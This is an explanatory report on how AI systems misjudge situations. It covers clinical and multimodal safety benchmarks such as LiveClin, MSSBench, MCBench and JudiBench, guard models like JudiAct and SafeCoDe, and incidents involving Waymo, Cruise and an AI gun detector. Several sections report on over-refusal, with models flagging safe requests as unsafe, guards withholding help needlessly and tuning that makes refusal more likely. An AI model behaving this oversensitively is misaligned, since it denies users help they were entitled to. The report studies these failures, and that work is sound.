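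Some invented figures show how much the missing fact can matter. Suppose 30 percent of such patients forgot the appointment and 70 percent have no way to get there. A reminder brings in 60 percent of those who forgot but only 5 percent of the others, so reminding everyone gets about 22 percent to the specialist. If the system first asks what prevented the visit, it can remind the patients who forgot and arrange transport for the rest. If transport brings in 60 percent of those who need it, 60 percent of all patients attend. Asking is worthwhile because it takes a few seconds and the answer determines which action to take.

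Li and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy, which they call context-switching. A single model would adapt to a new specialty, region or professional role while in use, without retraining. For this patient, they suggest a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. Their paper is a perspective article and tests neither idea. Offering the chatbot could itself be a contextual error if the patient has no reliable internet connection or needs a biopsy.

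### Errors along a clinical pathway

A patient's context also grows over time, as each test changes what the previous ones mean. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this, with 6,605 questions based on 1,407 case reports published in the first half of 2025. Of these questions, 41.9 percent require the model to interpret an image or table. One case starts with a 30-year-old woman whose knee has hurt for two years. The model has to interpret an X-ray, choose the next test, identify a tumour from a tissue sample and select chemotherapy. Later questions cover the cancer's spread to her spine and lungs. The whole conversation stays in the context window.

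The best of 26 models got every question right in only 35.7 percent of cases. This standard is strict because the average case has 4.69 questions. A model that answered 80 percent of questions correctly, with independent errors, would get every question right in only about 35 percent of cases. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, released in April and August 2025, ranked highest. On a sample of 100 cases, they scored slightly above attending physicians and below chief physicians. Newer models may do much better.

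Different models tended to fail at different points. Leading commercial models such as o3 made the most errors in the middle of a case, when they had to combine findings into a diagnosis. Open models specialised in medicine made more of their errors near the end, during follow-up, while GLM-4V-9B, a small general model, made more of its errors early. Wang and colleagues attribute the late errors to a loss of earlier information. They did not test this by repeating the key facts before the last questions, and the late questions also cover different medical knowledge, which might explain the errors instead.

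Prior knowledge may also have raised some scores. In a pilot study, GPT-5 completed up to 45 percent of older cases, but almost 10 percentage points fewer of those published after its training data ended. The model could have remembered some of the older reports, or the newer ones could involve medicine it had not learned. The questions may have favoured o3, which wrote and screened them, although 239 physicians took part in the checks.

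LiveClin tests whether a model uses the information it has. Its reviewers kept only questions whose answers follow from the material shown, so a model never needs to report that a vital result is missing. The closest questions ask for the best next diagnostic test, but the answer options already show that a test is needed. To find out whether a model notices a missing scan, a hospital would have to delete some scans from the cases.

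### Checking whether the image mattered

A model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether an image arrived, since models described missing images without any sign of doubt. A better estimate compares the answer's probability with and without the image:

contribution of the image = log (probability with the image ÷ probability without it)

If "melanoma" has a probability of 0.62 with the photograph and 0.60 without it, the photograph's contribution is the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.60, or about 0.03, so the photograph has hardly affected the answer. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, the contribution is about 2.2. A low value is a reason to check the answer more closely, but it doesn't prove an error, because the image may support an answer that was already likely without it.

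The comparison requires running the model at least once more for each question. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study in which a system of heart-imaging models made this comparison and also compared responses to reworded questions. They report that the system reduced its mirage rate to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. When an upload fails completely, counting the attachments in software is more reliable and takes less computation.

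### Looking again, declining and asking

When an image is too poor to read, another look helps only if it can correct the original problem. Suppose a model has to tell whether a medicine label says 5 mg or 50 mg, which are equally likely. It reads 5 mg in a blurred photograph, and its readings of such photographs are correct 80 percent of the time, so the odds that the label says 5 mg are 4 to 1. If it also reads 5 mg in a second photograph and its errors are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If the same reflection hides the last digit in both photographs, the odds stay at 4 to 1. The system should therefore ask for a photograph from a different angle or in different light rather than enlarge the original, which can't restore detail the camera never recorded.

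A system that declines to answer avoids confidently making something up, but someone with a melanoma who is told only "I can't assess this image" may wait another month to see a doctor. The system can reduce that delay by explaining what is wrong with the photograph and when the user should see a doctor rather than retake it.

A system can ask users for context that no photograph would supply, but if it asks too readily, most of its requests will go to people who have nothing important to add. An AUC of 0.978 is consistent with a threshold that catches 92 percent of the questions that need more context and wrongly flags 8 percent of the others. On PRISM's test set, where half the questions needed more context, 92 percent of the resulting requests would be necessary. If only 200 of every 10,000 real questions needed it, the system would catch 184 of them but also flag 784 others, so about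 four in five requests would be unnecessary. A higher threshold would reduce these interruptions but miss more users at risk.

PRISM also doesn't identify which fact is missing. There are 13 attributes to choose from, and a question is useful if its answer would change the advice. The model doesn't need to ask the woman with the buzzing outlet about her age or hands if it would tell anyone to switch off the circuit and call an electrician. When shown a photograph of baklava, the model can say that it contains nuts and that anyone with a nut allergy should not eat it. This warning protects the allergic user without delaying anyone else with a question, although MPS-Bench would give it the lowest score for personalisation.

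## When does the situation decide whether an answer is safe?

A user photographs a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia-based window cleaner under the kitchen sink and asks an assistant, "What's a good ratio for mixing these?" The photograph is harmless by itself, and so is the question, which could just as well be about oil and vinegar. A filter that checks the picture and the words separately will pass both, even though mixing these two products would produce toxic gas.

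An assistant that answers with a ratio is undersensitive, because it treats a dangerous situation as safe, while one that refuses to discuss oil and vinegar is oversensitive, because it treats a safe situation as dangerous. A useful test has to measure both errors, since a system could avoid the first by refusing everything and the second by answering everything.

### Harmless parts and a dangerous whole

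*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of cases like the two bottles, in which the picture and the text are each safe but the combination leads to an unsafe answer. Its 167 items cover nine areas, including self-harm, illegal activities and privacy violations, according to *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). In early trials with GPT-4V, the researchers identified three abilities that a model needs: integration, knowledge and reasoning. In the bottle example, integration means connecting "these" to the bottles in the picture, knowledge means knowing that bleach and ammonia react, and reasoning means predicting that the user will probably follow the recipe indoors. A failure in any of them can produce a dangerous answer.

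As in the earlier example of the cats and dogs, combining separate verdicts cannot solve the problem. Bleach and ammonia get the same two verdicts as oil and vinegar, but only bleach and ammonia are dangerous to mix. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Palaskar and colleagues, using their VLSU benchmark, found that models struggle with such combined judgments in borderline cases even when they classify each input separately.

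He and colleagues also ran SIUO on Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer, small open model from 2025. Only 47.3 percent of its answers were both safe and effective. A refusal counts as ineffective, so a model can't do well by declining everything. The score is approximate because a larger Qwen model judged the answers, and it agreed with human reviewers on the safety of 41 out of 50 answers.

### The same request in two places

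MSSBench tests whether an assistant changes its response when the scene changes. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a user who asks how to practise running. The assistant should give advice if the picture shows a clear path, but point out the danger if it shows the user near the edge of a cliff.

To build the chat part of the benchmark, the researchers started with everyday photographs and had GPT-4o propose an activity that was safe in each one, then a place where the same activity would be dangerous. For a baseball field, the activity was swinging a bat and the dangerous place was inside a shop. They found pictures of the dangerous places by web search, checked them by hand and had GPT-4o write questions that implied the activity. The full benchmark has 1,960 request-and-picture pairs, half safe and half unsafe. Of these, 1,200 are chat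 questions and 760 are household instructions for a robot.

Later studies report chat scores for two newer open models. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and He and colleagues give those for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Model | Correct in safe situations (%) | Correct in unsafe situations (%) |
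|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 99.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5 | 34.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 |

All six models handled the safe situations well but missed most of the dangers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 2024 models, missed 56.5 percent. The newer models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest commercial systems of 2026 would perform, and none of these studies tested those systems. The studies used different judges, so small differences between rows are unreliable.

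Zhou and colleagues then asked the 2024 models directly whether the user's request or intention was safe. All of them did better on average, and GPT-4o improved the most, so the models could recognise some of the dangers they had missed but had not checked for them. The question also made the models flag more safe situations as unsafe. In one case, Gemini claimed without support that parking in front of or behind a car was dangerous.

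Poor use of the picture also contributed to the errors. Open models sometimes mentioned the decisive detail when they described a picture but ignored it when they judged the request. Zhou and colleagues therefore used separate model calls to infer the user's intention, describe the picture, judge safety and answer. This raised average accuracy for almost all the models, but it took longer and still left many errors.

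### Needless refusals

*MOSSBench* (2024) tests for oversensitivity with harmless requests that a model may mistake for dangerous ones. Its categories are exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation. It traces refusals through three stages: perceiving the picture, working out the user's intention and judging safety. If a model refuses to describe an ordinary parade, for example, it may have mistaken a prop for a weapon, assumed that the user wanted to hurt someone, or applied a rule against violence too broadly.

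Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused only 5.0 percent of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. The model also missed nearly 93 percent of the dangers in MSSBench's chat questions, so it probably refused few harmless requests because it rarely refused anything, not because it judged them well.

The tests were repeated with blank pictures to see whether the real ones mattered. The refusal rate on MOSSBench rose only to 6.4 percent, and the MSSBench scores hardly changed. With the real pictures, the model failed to give ordinary help in 5.8 percent of safe chat situations and responded cautiously in 7.3 percent of unsafe ones. With blank pictures, the figures were 5.9 and 7.3 percent. Because the same questions appear in both halves of the test, the model could not tell safe situations from unsafe ones when the pictures were blank. The 1.4-point gap between the halves must therefore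 come from randomness or scoring, so the 1.5-point gap with the real pictures is no evidence that the model used them.

### Adding sound

Sometimes a sound decides whether an answer is safe. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which each scenario combines a picture, a sound clip and a written utterance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios as rules, such as "if this condition and that condition hold, then unsafe", and then changed one or two conditions to create a safe version of each unsafe scenario. Other models generated the pictures and sounds, and people removed unrealistic scenarios and poor matches.

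The abstract gives the benchmark's size as 1,196 pairs, but other parts of the paper give it as 1,196 scenarios. The detailed counts support the second figure, since they list 596 pairs (1,192 scenarios) and four unpaired scenarios.

Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 64.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Its results for each type of harm show why that average describes its behaviour poorly.

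| Type of harm | Unsafe cases correct (%) | Safe cases correct (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 80.6 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Property damage | 84.6 | 59.3 | 72.0 |
| Social harm | 44.0 | 62.6 | 53.3 |
| Illegal harm | 73.3 | 32.6 | 53.0 |

For social harm, which includes harassment, discrimination and privacy violations, Gemini missed 56 percent of the unsafe cases. For illegal harm, it flagged 73.3 percent of the unsafe cases, but also 67.4 percent of the safe ones. Its average accuracy was almost the same in both categories, and it did not separate safe from unsafe cases well in either. A prompt that made the model more cautious would probably help with social harm but make the errors on illegal harm worse.

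Two models can also have the same average accuracy but make opposite errors. On social harm, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B was correct on 82.6 percent of safe cases and 22.6 percent of unsafe ones, while InternOmni was correct on 28.6 percent of safe cases and 76.6 percent of unsafe ones. Both averaged 52.6 percent.

### Replacing pictures and sounds with words

Luong and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions to find out whether the models failed to perceive the danger or failed to reason about it. Accuracy improved clearly for the three open models they tested, and they conclude that the models struggle to extract the relevant facts from images. This is plausible, but the pictures were generated from these same descriptions, which may also have helped the models by singling out the decisive details.

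Replacing sounds with descriptions helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B but hurt Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and InternOmni. Luong and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. This explanation is weak because they count InternOmni among the smaller models here, but among the larger ones when they explain why it improved with descriptions of both picture and sound.

The researchers also gave three models the conditions from each scenario's rule as text, without the verdict. Accuracy on unsafe cases rose to between 98 and 99.8 percent, but accuracy on safe cases fell by 17 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to about 41 percent, and by 37 and 46 points for the two Qwen models. Better perception alone would not fix these judgments, because the models had the relevant facts and still treated most safe cases as unsafe, often because one condition sounded alarming.

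In a further test, the models received the picture, sound and utterance along with both rules from the pair, and had to decide which rule applied. Average accuracy was still only 65 to 74 percent, and for social and illegal harm it was 57 to 64 percent. This suggests a problem with perception, because the rules named the conditions and the models mainly had to check them against the evidence.

### Four ways to respond

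A system needs more than a verdict of safe or unsafe to decide how to help. He et al. describe a user who asks where the elevator is while the picture shows flames and smoke. Sending the user to the elevator could be fatal, but refusing to answer would leave them in a burning building without directions. If the user instead wants to use a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the system first needs information about what the extinguisher contains and which fires it is suitable for.

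JudiBench, the benchmark they published in November 2026, therefore has four possible actions.

- Allow: give ordinary help.
- Warn: help, but include a necessary warning or restriction. The elevator question calls for a warning and directions to a safe exit.
- Review: ask for clarification or verification, because a fact that determines whether the help is permissible is missing or a rule requires a check. This is the right response to the extinguisher question.
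- Refuse: withhold help that a rule prohibits.

The benchmark applies these actions to 2,371 requests and 2,903 proposed answers. Reviewers judge a proposed answer by its own content, so a safe refusal of a harmful request gets the label "allow".

He and colleagues also built JudiAct, a guard that chooses among the four actions. A guard is a model that checks the requests sent to another model or the answers that model produces. They trained JudiAct from Qwen3-VL-4B on 20,126 labelled examples. It writes three short notes before choosing an action. In one annotated example, a user wants to lift a crate with a sling from a workshop cupboard.

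1. The fact records what the input shows or the user states. The sling has torn fibres, and the user plans to put a load on it. JudiAct writes this note without access to the safety rules, so that their wording cannot influence the description.
2. The condition states what must change or what someone must verify. Damaged lifting gear should stay out of use until a competent person has assessed it.
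3. The rule note links the fact to one of the rules, in this case the rule on public safety.

JudiAct then checks the three notes together with the original picture, request and rules, and predicts the action. For the crate, the correct action is "warn", but it would be "allow" if the user wanted the same sling for a lesson without any load.

### How much the guard improved

The main measure is the F1 score, which a model can raise only by using an action when it is needed and avoiding it when it isn't:

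F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When a model has to decide whether to warn a user, for example, precision is the share of its warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of cases needing a warning that received one. A model with perfect precision that warned in only 3 percent of the cases needing a warning would have an F1 of about 6 percent.

| Correct action for the request | Qwen3-VL-4B, F1 (%) | JudiAct, F1 (%) |
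|---|---|---|
| Allow | 71.7 | 82.9 |
| Warn | 6.2 | 76.2 |
| Review | 27.4 | 61.3 |
| Refuse | 70.1 | 80.8 |
| Average | 43.8 | 75.3 |

The base model handled the two extremes fairly well but was very poor at warning. JudiAct raised the average on proposed answers from 42.5 to 71.2 percent.

The same team built the guard, its training data and the benchmark. JudiAct learned from thousands of examples labelled by the same procedure as the test, while the base model had only the rules and definitions in its prompt, so some of the gain must come from learning when these annotators consider a warning necessary. The three notes contributed little to the average. A version trained only to predict the action reached 73.8 percent on requests, achieving 95 percent of the gain.

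A harder part of JudiBench has 170 pairs that test how the picture and the request combine. The JudiAct guard chose both actions correctly in 83 pairs, the same number as its base model, and a system that allowed everything would have got 81. JudiAct did better than its base model on the 89 pairs where at least one request needed intervention (31 correct, compared with 6), but worse on the 81 pairs where both requests deserved ordinary help (52 correct, compared with 77).

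JudiBench also has 60 groups in which the effect of changing the request depends on the picture, the interaction described earlier. JudiAct chose the correct action for all four combinations of request and picture in 20 of these groups, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger model without the special training, did so in 22. Qwen3-VL-8B allows nearly everything, which helps it here because most of the correct actions are "allow". It did not correctly label the risk of all four combinations in any group, while JudiAct did so in 19.

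On nine tests by other researchers, which offer a more independent check, placing JudiAct in front of Qwen3-VL-4B raised the average score from 72.3 to 78.9 percent. The improvement came partly from tests of openly harmful requests and picture-based attacks. On SIUO, where each part of the input is harmless on its own, the share of safe and effective answers fell from 47.3 to 43.7 percent. On the chat half of MSSBench, JudiAct recognised only about one more unsafe situation in every hundred. Nearly all its improvement on MSSBench came from the robot instructions, where it also rejected many safe instructions.

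### Steering the first words of an answer

Liu and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 with SafeCoDe, which changes the probabilities of words while a model writes its answer and requires no training. It first adjusts the scores of possible next tokens with a form of the contrastive decoding described earlier, using a noisy copy of the picture:

adjusted scores = scores with the real picture − α × scores with the noisy picture

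The number α sets the strength of the correction. A second model then receives the question, the picture and a caption from a stronger model such as GPT-4o, and classifies the situation as safe or unsafe. If the situation is classified as unsafe, SafeCoDe adds a fixed amount to the scores of tokens that begin refusals, such as "I'm sorry". If it is classified as safe, SafeCoDe subtracts a fixed amount from those scores. SafeCoDe makes these adjustments only for about the first five tokens, because the opening words of a response usually determine whether the model helps or refuses.

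A small change can reverse the response. If "Sure" has a score of 3 and "Sorry" has a score of 1, the odds favour "Sure" by e², or about 7.4 to 1. Adding 4 to the score for "Sorry" makes the odds about 7.4 to 1 in favour of "Sorry".

The comparison with a noisy picture, used alone, improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's chat answers only slightly. Recognition of unsafe situations rose from 7.3 to 9.5 percent, and needless refusals on MOSSBench fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent. Liu and colleagues report that adding the safety verdict gave the best balance between missed dangers and needless refusals on all four open models they tested. AdaShield-Adapt, an earlier method that adds safety instructions to the prompt, often caught more dangers than an unprotected model but refused many more harmless requests.

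Much of SafeCoDe's success may depend on the other models it uses. If the caption leaves out the cliff and the judge also misses it, SafeCoDe will discourage a refusal that the main model might otherwise have given. Its two verdicts also fit the elevator question poorly. An "unsafe" verdict makes "I'm sorry" more likely, but the user needs to know where the stairs are. JudiAct can request a warning with directions, but it takes a median of 4.5 seconds to decide, before or after the other model has written its answer.

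### The price of caution

A guard that catches more danger usually interferes with more safe requests. When He and colleagues used JudiAct to check finished answers to MSSBench's chat questions, correct responses rose from 29.3 to 34.3 percent in unsafe situations and fell from 96.5 to 91.5 percent in safe ones. Half of the benchmark's situations are unsafe, so the gain and loss cancelled out and the average did not change.

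Real users are in danger much less often. If 1 in 100 requests were unsafe, 10,000 requests would include 100 unsafe ones and 9,900 safe ones. The guard would handle 5 more of the unsafe requests correctly but intervene needlessly in 495 more of the safe ones. The guard would be worthwhile only if missing a danger were at least 99 times as bad as a needless intervention.

Some unnecessary interventions do more harm than others. An unneeded sentence about ventilation takes the user a few seconds to read, while a refusal may withhold medical information that the user needs. This is the best argument for giving a system more than two actions to choose from. In the 170 pairs above, 119 different requests deserved ordinary help. JudiAct added an unnecessary warning to 35 of them but withheld help from only 3, while its base model withheld help from 5.

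Another guard, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, does too little to preserve useful answers. With it in place, Qwen3-VL-4B responded safely to 99.96 percent of the requests in VLSBench, which has no safe items. But the model's score on SIUO, which requires a useful answer, fell from 47.3 to 18.6 percent.

### Who decides what counts as safe

All these scores treat one label as correct, but people often disagree about which label is correct. For JudiBench, two annotators independently chose an action for each of 27,819 cases and agreed on 85.5 percent. They would have agreed on about 41 percent by chance, given how often each annotator chose each action. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.755, meaning that they achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement over chance.

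The annotators agreed much less on some actions than on others. The last column of this table shows the share of cases where both annotators chose the action, out of those where at least one did.

| Action | Both chose it | Only one chose it | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15,344 | 2,247 | 87 |
| Refuse | 3,213 | 1,349 | 70 |
| Review | 2,256 | 1,496 | 60 |
| Warn | 2,974 | 2,972 | 50 |

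When one annotator thought a warning was right, the other agreed only half the time. He et al. report 91 percent agreement between "warn" and "review", but this figure covers only cases where both annotators chose one of those two actions. It excludes the most common dispute, which was whether to warn or help freely. Only 82 of the 4,032 disagreements were between helping freely and refusing.

Three other annotators settled the disputes by vote, and the winning action became the label. A model that chooses the losing action gets no credit, even if a careful person made the same choice. JudiAct's large gain on "warn" therefore means that it matches the winning vote more often on the action that people found hardest to agree about.

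The annotators also shared a set of 15 rules, so their disagreements were not about what the rules should be. One rule sends personal diagnoses and drug doses to review, and another prohibits reproducing song lyrics. But a hospital might want a different rule that lets its assistant discuss doses freely with doctors. JudiAct can adapt to some rule changes. In 24 pairs where a different rule required a different action, it got both actions right in 20, compared with 4 for its base model.

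Some of the labels in MCBench are also debatable. One scenario, labelled safe, combines driving, a text notification and a voice command. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as unsafe because even a spoken message can distract a driver, and Luong and colleagues present this as an example of exaggerated risk. One of the benchmark's rules treats a calm-looking scene with whispered conversation and intimidating language as a safe private discussion, so a model that flags the intimidation counts as oversensitive.

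## What has happened when deployed systems misread a situation?

Benchmark designers settle the correct answer in advance, but when a system in public use misreads a situation, investigators have to work out afterwards what data its sensors picked up, how it interpreted that data and why it acted as it did.

The most detailed public records concern Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles for a safety defect must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The manufacturer writes this report itself, so it shows what the manufacturer admits but is not an independent finding. Waymo's driving software differs from the question-answering models in most of the experiments described so far, so those models' internal faults may not explain what its cars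 did.

### Water that the car detected

In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall followed an April 20 incident in which an empty car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* links the recall to severe weather in San Antonio, where floodwater swept an empty Waymo into a creek.

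This account rules out only the simplest form of the first point of failure, because the car did detect the water. The software may have underestimated the depth, given the danger too little weight, or lacked a rule to stop when the way ahead was "possibly impassable". We can't tell which from the filing, because Waymo left the space for the cause blank.

Slowing down is a sensible response to gravel or a pothole, where the harm depends on speed, and it gives the sensors more time. But deep water can carry away a slow car too, so slowing helps only if the car stops before it reaches the water.

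On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. This interim remedy makes a car less likely to encounter a flood, but the filing describes no change in how a car responds to one. Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

A month later, on May 20, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one of its inputs. The company did not answer the newspaper's question about floods that no weather forecast would predict, such as those caused by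 a burst water main.

A passenger told AJC that her Waymo got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If she was right about the speed, this differed from the behaviour described in the recall, and the software may not have detected the water at all, though her account alone can't establish that.

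### A bus that the car stopped for

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, that led the regulator to investigate. A Waymo approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

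Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025 it released a version that changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. This version could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the road.

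The car had therefore recognised that it should stop, but a second rule, to clear the way, overrode the first. The stop arm was relevant to both rules, because a bus with its arm out is normally waiting for children and a car that stays still is not delaying it. The fix prevents the software from putting clearing the way ahead of waiting.

Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. The Austin school district alone counted 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official's email to Waymo. An incident need not lead to a citation, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the filing does not account for the additional incidents. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Any violations before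 the August release must have had another cause.

On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. It is therefore unclear whether the cars failed to recognise what the cones meant or gave them too little weight. In six earlier events in Phoenix, the cars had not recognised signs showing that entry ramps were closed.

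Waymo's June update was meant to improve both recognition and priorities, but it may not have been enough. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that Waymo issued another recall in November after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and that the cars will stay off freeways until Waymo has a final fix.

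### After the school bus fix

Waymo finished installing its school bus fix on November 17, 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). But the violations continued, and by late January the Austin district had documented 23.

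On November 6, 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. NHTSA states that most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the fix. It treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

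According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* adds that Waymo promised to answer the regulator's questions and that it supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

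The fix may have reduced incidents even if the majority came after it. The faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose NHTSA had identified 40 incidents, 16 in those two months and 24 in the following nine months of school. Sixty percent would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 8 to 2.7. If the number of cars or miles driven had also grown, the rate per car or mile would have fallen even more.

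The later incidents show that Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The company's explanation of the original fault does not establish why, and the query has not yet determined the causes. Waymo's reply also covers less than it may seem to, because a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation and few school buses run in summer.

### When the decision goes to a person

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one event after the fix in much more detail. It is a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan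 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

The car asked for help, as a system should when it lacks context, but the human agent gave it the wrong answer. The report doesn't explain what the agent could see or how the software combined the answer with its own sensor readings, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

A person's answer is still only evidence. Suppose the car's sensors make it 90 percent sure that the signals are active, and remote staff answer wrongly 5 percent of the time, whether or not the signals are active. If staff answer "no", the odds that the signals are active fall from 9:1 to 9:19, which is a 32 percent chance. If the loss is 100 for passing an active bus and 1 for waiting, the car should keep waiting. With these invented figures, a "no" would justify driving on only if staff made fewer than about one error in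 900 answers.

Remote staff can also be too busy to answer quickly. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later wrote that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks staff for confirmation. By its account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. The company said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

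Such a backlog can grow quickly. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 10 arrive, no car waits long. If a power cut raises arrivals to 60 a minute, 600 requests are waiting after half an hour, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Staffing for an average day fails here because one cause makes every car uncertain at the same time. Waymo told AJC that its staff can suggest manoeuvres and supply context, but do not drive the cars remotely.

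A correct human judgment can also fail to reach the people who act on an alert. In October 2025, an AI gun-detection system made by Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's safety staff cancelled the alert after reviewing it and finding no weapon. But the principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers handcuffed the student at gunpoint and searched him before establishing that he had no gun.

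Omnilert said that the system had worked as intended, because it sends possible threats to people for verification. That describes the software's part, but the safeguard also required everyone who had received the alert to learn the result of the verification. The reviewers had found no threat, but the police were still acting on the alert. A more accurate detector would make such cases rarer, and automatically sending the cancellation to the principal and police could have prevented this one without any change to the detector.

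### Two collisions with pedestrians

The best-known earlier case involved Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company at the time. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had failed to keep track of the woman. Pulling over clears the road after a minor collision, but it was the wrong action with a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to filing a false report. This omission is a good reason to check a company's account against video or another independent record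 where possible.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) records that the car was within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo stated that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

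That comparison concerns how fast the car reacted. It doesn't address whether the surroundings called for a lower speed before the child appeared, which is one of the questions NHTSA is investigating. The difference could matter a great deal. For constant braking, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the two speeds:

distance ∝ (starting speed)² − (final speed)²

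For 17 and 6 mph, the difference between the squared speeds is 289 − 36 = 253. Stopping from 15 mph requires only 225, so a car starting at that speed, with the same braking over the same distance, would have stopped before reaching her. This estimate is rough because the published speeds are approximate and a slower car would have reached that spot at a different moment. But it shows how one collision could involve both a fast reaction and a failure to use the context.

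### What incidents and crash rates can measure

Waymo's overall crash record looks much better than these cases might suggest. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's claim that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. The second figure roughly matches Peña's claim of "twelve times fewer". Both comparisons are Waymo's own, and they depend on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and conditions where its cars drive. NPR adds that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer.

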